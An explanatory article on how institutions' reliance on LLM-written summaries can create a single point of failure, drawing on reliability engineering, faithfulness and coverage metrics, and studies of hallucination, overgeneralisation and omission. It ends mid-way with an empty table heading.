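# AI Summaries as a Single Point of Failure in Institutional Knowledge

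## Single point of failure: the idea and the argument

An AI summary is a short text that a large language model (LLM) writes to stand in for a longer one. An LLM is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. Legislatures, courts, newsrooms and firms increasingly use these summaries to learn what their documents contain. Critics argue that this creates a single point of failure, an engineering term for a component with no backup, whose failure makes the whole system fail. If everyone in an institution learns about a document from the same summary, one mistake in it can mislead them all.

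In a hypothetical case, a nine-member state legislative committee is considering a 60-page bill on backup generators in care homes. An aide asks an LLM for a one-page summary. The summary is clear and lists only provisions that are in the bill: care homes must install a generator within two years, inspectors will test it annually, and fines start at $5,000. But it omits a clause on page 47 that exempts homes with fewer than 40 beds, which are most of the care homes in the state. All nine members read the summary, none opens the bill, and they approve it believing it will protect every care-home resident in the state from the next blackout.

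### How a model summarises

Computer scientists distinguish between extractive summaries, for which a program copies sentences from the source material, and abstractive summaries, for which it writes new ones. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, describe extraction as a yes-or-no decision about each sentence. The program marks a much smaller number of sentences as important and copies those. An abstractive program writes one word at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the source and what it has written so far, and then adds a word. This process doesn't include checking the finished summary against the source, so a developer who wants that check has to add it.

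LLMs write abstractive summaries by default because developers train them to continue text. *Scaling Up Summarization* (2024) called extractive summarisation by prompt templates nearly unfeasible, though that judgement applied to the models of its time.

Zhang and colleagues call extractive summaries inherently faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in them, and warn that abstractive ones may contain hallucinations, which are statements the source doesn't support. But copying doesn't prevent omissions, so a program could have copied the generator rule word for word and still skipped page 47.

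The survey's worked example has a harmless omission of this kind. It pairs a news article with three summaries, one human-written, one extractive and one abstractive. The article is about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a moving 400-foot observation wheel in Orlando. Wallenda told reporters that this stunt was different because of the wheel's size and because he would not use a pole. All three summaries omit the pole. The human-written one also gives 1978 as the year of his great-grandfather's fatal fall, a date that does not appear in the article as the survey prints it.

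Summaries also differ in their input. Some condense a single document, while others condense several documents on one topic, so the program must also choose among sources and handle conflicts between them. A query-focused summary, such as the one above a page of search results, answers a question, and a retrieval step often selects the text first. In *LFOSum* (2024), a system for summarising long-form opinions, software retrieves the top K sentences for a query term, and the LLM receives only those sentences and its instructions. If retrieval misses a sentence, even a very good model can't include it in the summary. If the aide had asked a search tool what the bill requires of care homes, the model might never have received the exemption.

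*An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) separates indicative summaries, which give a brief overview of what a document contains, from informative ones, which cover all its key points. Readers can't tell the two apart by how tidy the page looks. The committee's nine members mistook an indicative summary for an informative one, as many people would.

### What an institution knows

Institutional knowledge here means what an organisation can act on, which is less than what its files contain. The exemption was in the legislature's files the whole time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003, found the same gap at NASA on a much larger scale. The shuttle programme had a wealth of data "tucked away in multiple databases" but no convenient way to use it for decisions.

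Some of what an organisation knows is in no file. Levitt and March (1988), writing on how organisations learn, describe a collective memory that "often endures but is sometimes lost". John Loeppky, in ITPro's *Maintaining institutional memory is hard enough*, gives the example of handshake agreements between bosses and disabled employees about what the employees need. A summary of the personnel files will not contain those agreements. An AI summary affects what people learn from the files before they act. It can subtract from what an institution knows, but it can also add to it, for example by informing a vote on a bill that nobody would otherwise have opened.

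### Series, parallel and common cause

Reliability engineers work out how likely a system is to fail from the way its parts connect. In a series system, every part has to work. TU Berlin's textbook *System Reliability* gives the reliability of such a system as the product of the reliabilities of its parts, R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ, so the system can never be more reliable than its least reliable part. If a plant needs two pumps and each works 70% of the time, each pump is a single point of failure, and both work only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time.

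A parallel system fails only when all its components fail, and TU Delft's *System Reliability* notes that engineers often call such a system redundant for this reason. A textbook from eCampusOntario gives the example of two parallel pumps that are each 70% reliable. The second pump works in 70% of the 30% of cases in which the first one fails, so the pair's reliability is 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 91%.

That figure holds only if the pumps fail for separate reasons. Suppose both draw their power from one line, which works 90% of the time. The pair then works 0.9 × 0.91, or about 82%, of the time. A third pump raises this to 88%, but even a hundred pumps cannot raise it above 90%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, gives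 the general rule that redundancy cannot reduce the probability of total failure below that of the common cause. Jones adds that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and recommends components that differ in technology and manufacturer and do not share control, power or location.

Nine legislators who each read the bill act as parallel checks for the exemption, because it goes unnoticed only if all nine miss it. If they all read the same one-page summary instead, that page becomes a single point of failure, because all nine could miss the exemption if the summary leaves it out.

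The analogy is imperfect. People notice when a pump stops working, but a summary that leaves something out reads as smoothly as a complete one. A summary can also fail on one fact and be right about others, so the committee's page may still serve it well on fines and inspections. Whether the page is a single point of failure also depends on what other sources of information legislators have. They could still learn about the missing clause if a care-home owner testifies about the exemption, or if the other chamber has a clerk whose job is to read bills.

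### Digests before AI

Institutions relied on summaries before computers existed. Law clerks write memos so that judges don't have to read every filing. Since the 1970s, several US Supreme Court justices have pooled their clerks, so that one clerk's memo on a petition goes to every justice in the pool. Ministers work from civil-service briefs and press digests. Newspapers have printed wire copy since the 1840s, and readers in hundreds of towns may get their only account of a speech from one agency reporter.

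James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958) describes how this works inside an organisation and calls it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself", to the rest of the organisation. In their example, which Hansen and Borch (2021) retell in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, somebody turns questionnaire data into statistical tables. Other people in the organisation receive only the tables, so they miss most of the doubts they would have had if they had read the questionnaires.

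On March and Simon's account, the person who receives an edited message can do little to check it. The recipient can ask whether it looks valid, hangs together and fits with other messages, but beyond that must rely on confidence in whoever edited it and knowledge of that source's biases. These checks are weaker when an LLM did the editing. Its prose nearly always hangs together, so coherence is weak evidence that a summary is sound. Agreement with other messages is also weak evidence if the same model wrote those. Few legislators know their software's biases well enough to say what it tends to skip, as a committee could for a clerk it had worked with for ten years.

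Hansen and Borch found something similar in finance, drawing on 182 interviews, 45 of them with people who were applying machine learning. The models absorbed uncertainty about markets but introduced uncertainty about why they gave the answers they did. Trading and risk models are not summarisers, but AI summaries seem to have a similar effect, reducing doubt about the material while adding doubt about the tool.

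Human digests have failed badly too. During Columbia's last flight, engineers assessed the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the shuttle. They presented their analysis on slides, including one headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The fact that should have alarmed everyone was at the bottom of that slide: the debris was far larger than the pieces in the data behind their damage model, 640 times larger by one estimate and 400 times by a later analysis. The briefing took 40 minutes even after heavy cuts, but mission managers got it as a three-minute discussion topic. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) wrote that information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy and that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

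The slide was only partly to blame. Managers had refused the engineers' request for images of the damage, and the leader of the management meetings hurried them towards the conclusion that the flight was safe. Other engineers' e-mails about their worries never reached those meetings. The condensed briefing could do so much harm because the other routes to the managers had also failed.

A digest can also leave out disagreement. SAGE, the group of scientists that advised the UK government on COVID-19, published minutes of its meetings. *COVID-19 and science advice on the 'Grand Stage'* examined a sample of them and found emphatic words such as "unanimous" but no explicit mention of disagreement. Dissent was likely, given how many people moved in and out of the discussions. This is an inference from attendance lists, but a minister who had only the minutes could not have made even this indirect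 check on the discussion.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the case against relying on AI summaries goes like this:

1. AI summaries sometimes misstate or leave out something that matters.
2. People act on them without going to the source.
3. Nobody placed to notice the mistake can correct it.
4. Many readers share the same errors, because they use the same summary or because the same or similar models wrote their separate summaries.

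So one fault can mislead an institution, or several at once.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for the claim about one institution. The claim about several also needs premise 4.

Premise 1 is easy to accept, mainly because "sometimes" could mean one summary in five or one in five thousand.

Premise 2 describes what the technology is for. Zhang and colleagues say the primary goal of summarisation is to let people grasp the main points without reading the entire text. *Survey on Abstractive Text Summarization* (2024) lists a reduced need to open the original files as a benefit of automatically summarising several documents. However, figures on AI use do not show how often people in institutions leave the source unopened. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, cites preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, in which 88% of parliaments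 report using AI. She also describes staff and members using tools that their parliaments have not approved, but neither finding shows how many votes relied on a summary that nobody checked.

The one-institution version depends most on premise 3, which is also the premise that varies most from place to place. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reported that US congressional staff were writing legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the lawyers who handle it said fixing an AI-drafted bill took longer than drafting one. Errors in these bills take time to fix, but they are unlikely to go unnoticed because specialists review the text. In the care-home case, by contrast, the person who drafted the exemption would have noticed within seconds that it was missing, but never saw the page.

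AI differs most from the clerk on premise 4. A clerk's blind spots mostly affect one office, and among the older digests only wire copy had a reach comparable to a popular model's. Suppose that the committee, its counterpart in the other chamber, and two newspapers all get one-page summaries from the same model. If the model tends to drop exemption clauses, the four summaries are not independent checks, and the newspapers that might have embarrassed the committee repeat its mistake. If the four used different models, the value of the extra summaries would depend on how strongly the models' errors are correlated, which needs to be measured.

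One can consistently accept one version and reject the other. Someone who thinks that models' errors are mostly scattered can still worry about a single committee relying on a single page. The remedies also differ. One person with a copy of the bill and a way to reach the members would have been enough to prevent the committee's error. With four institutions, that person's correction has to reach all of them, or each institution needs its own reader who doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

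Both versions of the argument are much more limited than the claims some critics of AI make. Hartzog and Silbey's *How AI Destroys Institutions* calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" because they erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people. The single-point-of-failure argument doesn't depend on those claims. It could be sound even in a legislature that AI has made better informed overall, since its conclusion is only that one fault *can* mislead the members. To advise against AI summaries, we would also need to know how often the fault occurs and what the members would have read otherwise. If they would have read nothing, then without the summary all nine would vote knowing only the bill's title.

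## Faithfulness: whether a summary says only what its source says

A summary is faithful when its source supports everything in it. Researchers usually check this one claim at a time. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim is unfaithful if it contradicts or misinterprets the document, or if nothing in the document could verify it.

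A faithful summary can still be false. Suppose the preamble of the generator bill says the state has 900 care homes, when it really has 600. A faithful summary would repeat the 900. If the model had picked up the right figure in training and wrote 600, the summary would be true but unfaithful. Legislators might prefer the true figure, but they would lose the chance to notice that the bill's sponsor had miscounted.

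Faithfulness also differs from coverage, which is the share of the source's important facts that the summary contains. The page that misled the nine legislators was faithful, since everything on it was in the bill.

### Contradictions and additions

An unfaithful claim can contradict the source or add something to it. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a contradiction. Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons for a birthday, and Robert tells her to text him the shop's address. In one small model's summary, Robert helps "by providing the address of the store", although he was the one who needed it.

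The human-written summary of the Wallenda article includes the year 1978, which does not appear in the article. The date may well be right, and nothing in the article conflicts with it.

Additions are harder to catch than contradictions. A reader can expose a contradiction by looking up one passage, but has to search the whole document to be sure a claim appears nowhere in it. How much additions matter depends on what the summary is for. A journalist explaining a study to the public needs background that the study leaves out, but a judge who must decide on the basis of a hearing transcript should not receive outside facts mixed into the testimony, even true ones.

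### How researchers measure it

To score a summary, researchers split it into atomic claims, each with one piece of information, and often replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. They then check each claim against the source and report the share that the source supports. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used four methods of this general kind to compare five LLMs with human writers.

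An entailment model tests a claim by estimating the probability that it follows from the source. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, ran such a model on each sentence in summaries of clinical trials and counted the sentence as faithful if the probability was above 0.5. Question-answering methods turn the summary into questions, such as "How often will inspectors test the generator?", then answer each from the summary and from the source and compare the answers. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that is given both texts and told to look for unsupported claims.

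Suppose another tool had given the committee this summary: "Care homes must install a backup generator within two years. Inspectors will test it every month, and fines start at $5,000. The bill follows last winter's blackout." The summary contains six claims.

| Claim | What is in the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Care homes must install a generator | The same | Supported |
| The deadline is two years | The same | Supported |
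| Inspectors will test the generator | The same | Supported |
| The tests are monthly | Annual tests | Contradicted |
| Fines start at $5,000 | The same | Supported |
| The bill follows last winter's blackout | Nothing about a blackout | Unsupported |

The bill supports four of the six claims, so the summary scores 67% by claim. It scores 33% by sentence, because only the opening sentence is entirely supported. If the checker can also search the web and finds news of the blackout, the score by claim rises to 83%. A leaderboard that counts whole summaries would record one hallucinated summary out of one.

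A longer summary is more likely to contain an error, even if the error rate per claim stays the same. If each claim has a 98% chance of being faithful to the source and errors are independent, a summary with 20 claims has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of containing no errors. A vendor that counts claims could therefore correctly advertise 98% faithfulness, while a critic who counts summaries could correctly report that about a third of these summaries contain a hallucination.

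### Leaderboards and their judges

The best-known public ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells AI search software. Every model is given the same articles and instruction to summarise them. A detection program scores each summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a vendor's guide to the project that dates its last update to May 2026, puts the test set at more than 7,700 unpublished articles of 50 to 24,000 words. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on them but stops outsiders from checking the results.

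The detector makes mistakes too. If it caught 90% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 10% of faithful ones, a model that is unfaithful 1% of the time would get a reported rate of about 11%, and a model that is unfaithful 5% of the time would get 14%. Most of the flags would be false alarms, and a fivefold difference between the models would look small.

Real judges score in roughly this range. When Si and colleagues tested LLMs on 12 detection tasks, GPT-4o averaged 76 out of 100, o3 averaged 82, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode averaged 84. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes Vectara's work and attributes the need for a newer judge, FaithJudge, to the limitations of existing detectors. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) FaithJudge is an LLM that sees examples of hallucinations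 marked by people before it grades. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for selected models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they cover question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

The human labels that researchers use to grade detectors are also unreliable. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) took two older collections of 1,600 and 235 news summaries, in which people had labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported words in each summary and give a reason. Two people then reviewed 141 cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the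 models 87% of the time in the larger collection and 71% in the smaller. With the corrected labels, Gemini's accuracy on the smaller collection rose from 88% to 96%.

So the old benchmarks seem to underrate models as detectors, though perhaps by less than these figures imply. The reviewers were two of the study's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding. When they disagreed, a majority vote settled the label, and the models had two of the five votes. Nobody re-examined the summaries on which the models and the original annotators agreed, so any mistake they shared stayed in the data. The corrections also raised the proportion of unfaithful summaries, from 18.4% to an estimated 20.5% in the larger collection, which suggests that the original annotators had missed errors.

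### Models and human writers in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 between March and May 2026. The models summarised Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers rated six unlabelled summaries, one by a person and five by the models. They ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. The human summaries did better on faithfulness and informativeness, while those by GPT and Claude did better on coherence. An institution that judges summaries by how well they read could therefore favour the less faithful ones.

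The claim-by-claim scores show the same pattern. When claims were checked against the source alone, the models averaged between 72% and 80% on four of the five collections, and the human writers between 80% and 85%. These scores do not show that a fifth of what the models write is invented.

The official summaries of EU laws scored only 85%. It is unlikely that 15% of their claims have no basis in the laws, so the checkers probably reject some sound claims. The gap of about six points between people and models is more informative than either score. But even that gap depends on one model, because GPT-5.4 split and tested the claims for all four methods. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used different models.

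The research papers were the exception. Their human summaries were news articles for the general public, which scored 69%, below all five models. The human scores recovered when the checkers could also consult the web, which suggests that most of what the writers had added was true background.

The models did worse on longer research papers. LLM judges scored human summaries as more faithful by 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of papers and by 0.57 points for the longest third. Asking each model to check its own draft against the source helped only a little, reducing the share of faithfulness comparisons won by human summaries from 68% to 64%.

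Other studies report better results. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about cancer papers with those of experts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash produced two and GPT-5 Nano seven. Zero errors in 75 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%, and a specific question leaves less room for error than a request for a summary. Williams cites a clinical study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They classed 44% of those hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

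These results differ partly because they count different things in different kinds of text. Good models seem to get most sentences right, but a long summary has many sentences that could be wrong.

### Small distortions

Liu and colleagues note that automatic checkers can detect coarse errors, such as a swapped name or a missing "not", but have difficulty detecting changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. Suppose a report says that inspectors closed a care home because its staff had left, and the summary says that the staff left because inspectors had closed it. The people and events match the source, but the summary makes the inspectors seem to be at fault instead of the home.

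The same researchers gave their own unpublished paper to the five models and asked for an abstract that preserved quantities and added nothing. The five abstracts contained eight errors, with at least one in each. GPT wrote that Claude had come closest to the human writers, when the paper reported that GPT had. Claude reported eight linguistic measures instead of seven and replaced the paper's measure of agreement between annotators with a different one. Gemini reversed a finding about which scores rise when models grade their own work. Somebody who had not read the paper would have had no reason to doubt any of these sentences. The test covered only one paper and its authors did the grading, though few people are better placed to spot such errors.

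A summary can misstate how certain its source is by dropping hedges. If a budget office writes that a rule "may raise fees by up to 4%", a summary that reads "will raise fees by 4%" keeps the subject and the number but removes the doubt. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions on this for an LLM judge, such as whether the summary drops words like "may" or presents a preliminary finding as an established fact.

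AI-assisted writing may lose hedges more generally. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers fell by 22.8% after LLMs came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" barely changed. This is only indirect evidence about summaries, because researchers wrote these abstracts for their own papers, perhaps with an LLM's help. Still, some sources may already have lost hedges before anyone summarises them.

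### Overgeneralised science

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source abstracts and articles to see whether the summaries made findings sound broader. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers or limits on who it applied to ("parental warmth is protective"), changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

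Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the increase above that number, in percentage points, when the researchers asked only for a summary and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
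| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested with that request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but did not test this. Lowering the temperature to zero, which makes a model's word choices less random, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

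They also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other experts, so summaries from a university press office might have compared less well with the models'.

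Some of the overgeneralisations are mild, such as changing "did not" to "does not" in a finding about coffee and irregular heartbeats. Others could mislead a doctor. One trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The percentages include both kinds, so they measure how often the models broadened a claim, not how often a reader would have been harmed.

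An ordinary hallucination score can miss this tendency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.3 70B have almost the same hallucination rate on the FaithJudge poster (16.1% and 16.4%), but LLaMA's increase in the table above is more than three times Claude's.

It is unclear whether 2026 models still overgeneralise this much. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and although they mostly did worse than their predecessors, that trend may not have continued. Williams tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 clinical trials, with instructions to use only information from the trial record. One annotator scored 51 pairs of trial records and summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Despite the instructions, claims that went beyond the data were the worst problem, averaging 1.55. Giving the models related research papers raised the share of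 supported sentences by only 1.3 percentage points. These results cover more than overgeneralisation, and one annotator's scores are weak evidence, but they give no reason to think that the problem has gone away.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept, but notes that a broad reading can be appropriate. DeepSeek-V3.1 often cited related findings or a scientific consensus to justify its interpretation of a general claim. A broader conclusion supported in this way may be true, but it does not tell the reader what the one study found.

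### Supported sentences in a misleading order

In a hypothetical trial designed to measure whether a heart drug prevents heart attacks, the drug prevented none. It lowered blood pressure slightly, and several patients stopped taking it because of bleeding. A summary opens with three sentences on blood pressure and puts the heart attacks and the bleeding in a subordinate clause at the end. The summary scores 100% because the source supports every claim and none of the main facts is missing, but many readers would still think the drug works. The Columbia slide had a similar layout, with a reassuring heading at the top and the size of the debris at the bottom.

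Researchers could widen the definition of faithfulness to include what readers infer. They could ask several people to write down the main conclusion after reading only the summary, then check those conclusions against the source. That would catch the heart-drug summary, but the score would depend on who the readers were, and careful editors can disagree about what belongs in the first sentence. It seems better to keep the definition narrow and score emphasis separately. Williams does this with a rating for selective reporting. The rating averaged 2.71 out of 3, so slanted emphasis was a much smaller problem than unsupported claims in that small sample.

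Liu and colleagues found that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers do. This limits how much slant a model adds, but it also makes the model more likely to keep the source's emphasis, which is a disadvantage when, for example, a bill's most important clause is on page 47.

### Using a faithfulness score

A high score is a good reason to choose one tool over another if the test documents resemble the institution's own. A result from short news articles is a poor guide to performance on 300-page inquiry reports, because the models' disadvantage grew with length. A buyer also needs to know whether the score counts claims, sentences or whole summaries, and who or what checked them.

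The score is an average, so it doesn't show which summaries are wrong. If the clinical rate of 1.47% applied to a legislature that circulated 500 summaries a year, each 20 sentences long, members would receive about 147 unsupported sentences a year, about 65 of them serious.

A program could get a perfect faithfulness score by copying the first three sentences of every bill, so evaluations need to measure coverage too.

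## Omission: what an accurate summary can leave out

Every summary leaves something out. An omission is material if the missing fact would have changed what the reader concluded or did. The nine legislators probably would have decided differently if the summary had included the exemption, so for them the omission was material.

Leaving out the exemption might not matter to every reader of the page. The manager of a 120-bed home who wants to know whether she must buy a generator still gets the right answer, because the exemption doesn't apply to her. But a man whose mother lives in a 25-bed home would be misinformed, because that home is exempt.

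*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from UC San Diego Health, where ten doctors tried out a tool that summarises patients' charts. One doctor complained that a summary left out a patient's tests for a kidney transplant, although they were in one of the notes it condensed. The omission might not matter to a colleague treating that patient's rash, but one choosing a painkiller might make a serious mistake, because some common painkillers can damage the kidneys.

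Some facts are material only in combination. Suppose the committee's page had mentioned the exemption but not that most of the state's care homes have fewer than 40 beds. A member who knew the sector would have seen the problem at once, while the other eight might have thought the exemption was a minor concession. Whether an omission is material therefore depends partly on what readers already know.

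Material omission is easy to confuse with compression, relevance and framing. Compression is how much shorter the summary is than the source. It determines how much has to be cut, but not which facts. The exemption would have taken about ten words, and a one-page summary had room for them. Relevance is whether a fact bears on the subject. The fuel the generators burn is relevant to the bill, but few members would change their vote over it. Framing is how a summary presents the facts it includes. The heart-drug summary contained all the main facts but misled readers by the order it put them in.

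Readers often want a summary to leave things out. Raters in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026) noted that some laboratory tests, relevant history and examination findings were missing, but they often praised the summaries for leaving out talk the receiving team didn't need.

### Measuring coverage

The formula for coverage is:

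coverage = important source facts in the summary ÷ important facts in the source

Suppose a legislative lawyer lists five important facts from the generator bill. The table compares the committee's page with an alternative an aide might have circulated.

| Important fact | Committee's page | Alternative page |
|---|---|---|
| Care homes must install a generator within two years | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors will test it annually | Yes | Yes |
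| Fines start at $5,000 | Yes | No |
| Homes with fewer than 40 beds are exempt | No | Yes |
| The state will pay for the inspections | No | No |
| **Coverage** | **3 ÷ 5 = 60%** | **3 ÷ 5 = 60%** |

The committee's page and the alternative page both score 100% for faithfulness and 60% for coverage, but only the alternative mentions the exemption. Weighting the facts by importance separates the two pages. If the exemption counts five times as much as each other fact, the committee's page scores 3 out of 9 (33%) for coverage and the alternative scores 7 out of 9 (78%).

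A summary can also score well on coverage while leaving out a condition. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a committee that approves an extension through June 2026. A summary that mentions the approval but not the date still counts as covering the decision. The researchers, who work on Cisco's Webex, therefore add a separate score for how much detail a summary keeps.

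### Who decides what is important

Both the formula and the weights depend on a list that someone has to write. If the bill's sponsor had written the list and left off the exemption, the committee's page would have scored 75%.

Independent judges often disagree about which details matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two advanced models graded the importance of the same details from medical consultations. Their agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another pair of models, using a written rubric on a larger set, reached 0.66. Clinicians disagree too. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 facts that AI summaries of hospital stays might have wrongly left out. At least one clinician called 141 of these meaningful omissions, but both did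 so for only 71.

Some of this disagreement arises because emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things in a chart. The San Diego tool used one fixed prompt for everyone, and Kahl and colleagues suspect that this caused some of its omissions.

Models also judge importance differently from people. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 models whose judgements of importance correlated only weakly with those of human readers. For Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission*, Edward Ross asked ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot to summarise the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about a debate between a Greek king and a monk. All three left out a female follower, the only woman who takes an active part in the story. Ross then gave Copilot its own summary and asked what important things it had missed.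 It listed much of the plot, but not her. Most readers may not need to know about this minor character, but a historian of women in Buddhism would. Asking Copilot to check its own summary was little help here because the same model judged importance both times.

### Why models leave things out

Some omissions happen because the model never receives the text. The San Diego tool, which ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4, could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) for the input and summary together. One doctor found that this limited a summary to two notes. Kahl and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1 can take 400,000 tokens, so this cause matters much less now. Output length is still limited, because busy readers want a page. Some models also tend to write short summaries. In tests on groups of videos, *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with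 MLLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's fluent summaries sometimes had lower coverage, apparently because they were shorter and more abstract.

Models may also neglect the middle of a long input. Earlier models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end, a pattern called "lost in the middle". *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes one explanation. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of its input as it predicts each word, and it gives too much weight to the words at either end, regardless of their content. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that many models ignore material in the middle of a source when they summarise it, which can leave out some speakers more than others.

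The effect has become small, at least for answering questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document around. For English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for a very small model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. However, a request for a summary doesn't specify what to look for the way a question does, so a model that could find the exemption when asked might still leave it out of a summary.

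*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with each part of their source and found them slightly more similar to the beginning. Average similarity was 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for both the middle and the end.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries of chatbot conversations most often missed turns from the middle. The conversations had only 4 to 20 turns, so input length is unlikely to explain the omissions. Perhaps the model gave more weight to the beginning and end, where people tend to put the main points. That is reasonable for most documents, but it fails when someone puts an important clause in the middle, whether by accident or to hide it.

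A preference for typical content could produce a similar pattern. Summaries of bills usually list duties, deadlines and penalties, and the committee's page has one of each. This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from the others, because unusual facts also tend to be short and to come late in a document.

Exceptions and conditions are especially easy to lose because the main sentence still reads well without them. "Care homes must install a generator" matches the bill's opening clause, so a checker who compares it with that clause will pass it. A stricter checker who also remembers page 47 might reject it, because "care homes" suggests all of them. In such cases, omission borders on the overgeneralisation that Peters and Chin-Yee measured.

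### How common omissions are

Omissions usually outnumber hallucinations in clinical summaries. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in those audits. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), reviewers checked 100 GPT-4 summaries. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the clinical study by Asgari and colleagues also measured omissions. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of medical text and used GPT-5 to label the errors.

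There are exceptions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe that could both see and hear made more wrong entries than omissions when recording medication histories. The table shows both kinds of error.

| Source | What the AI condensed or recorded | Omissions | Hallucinations or wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|
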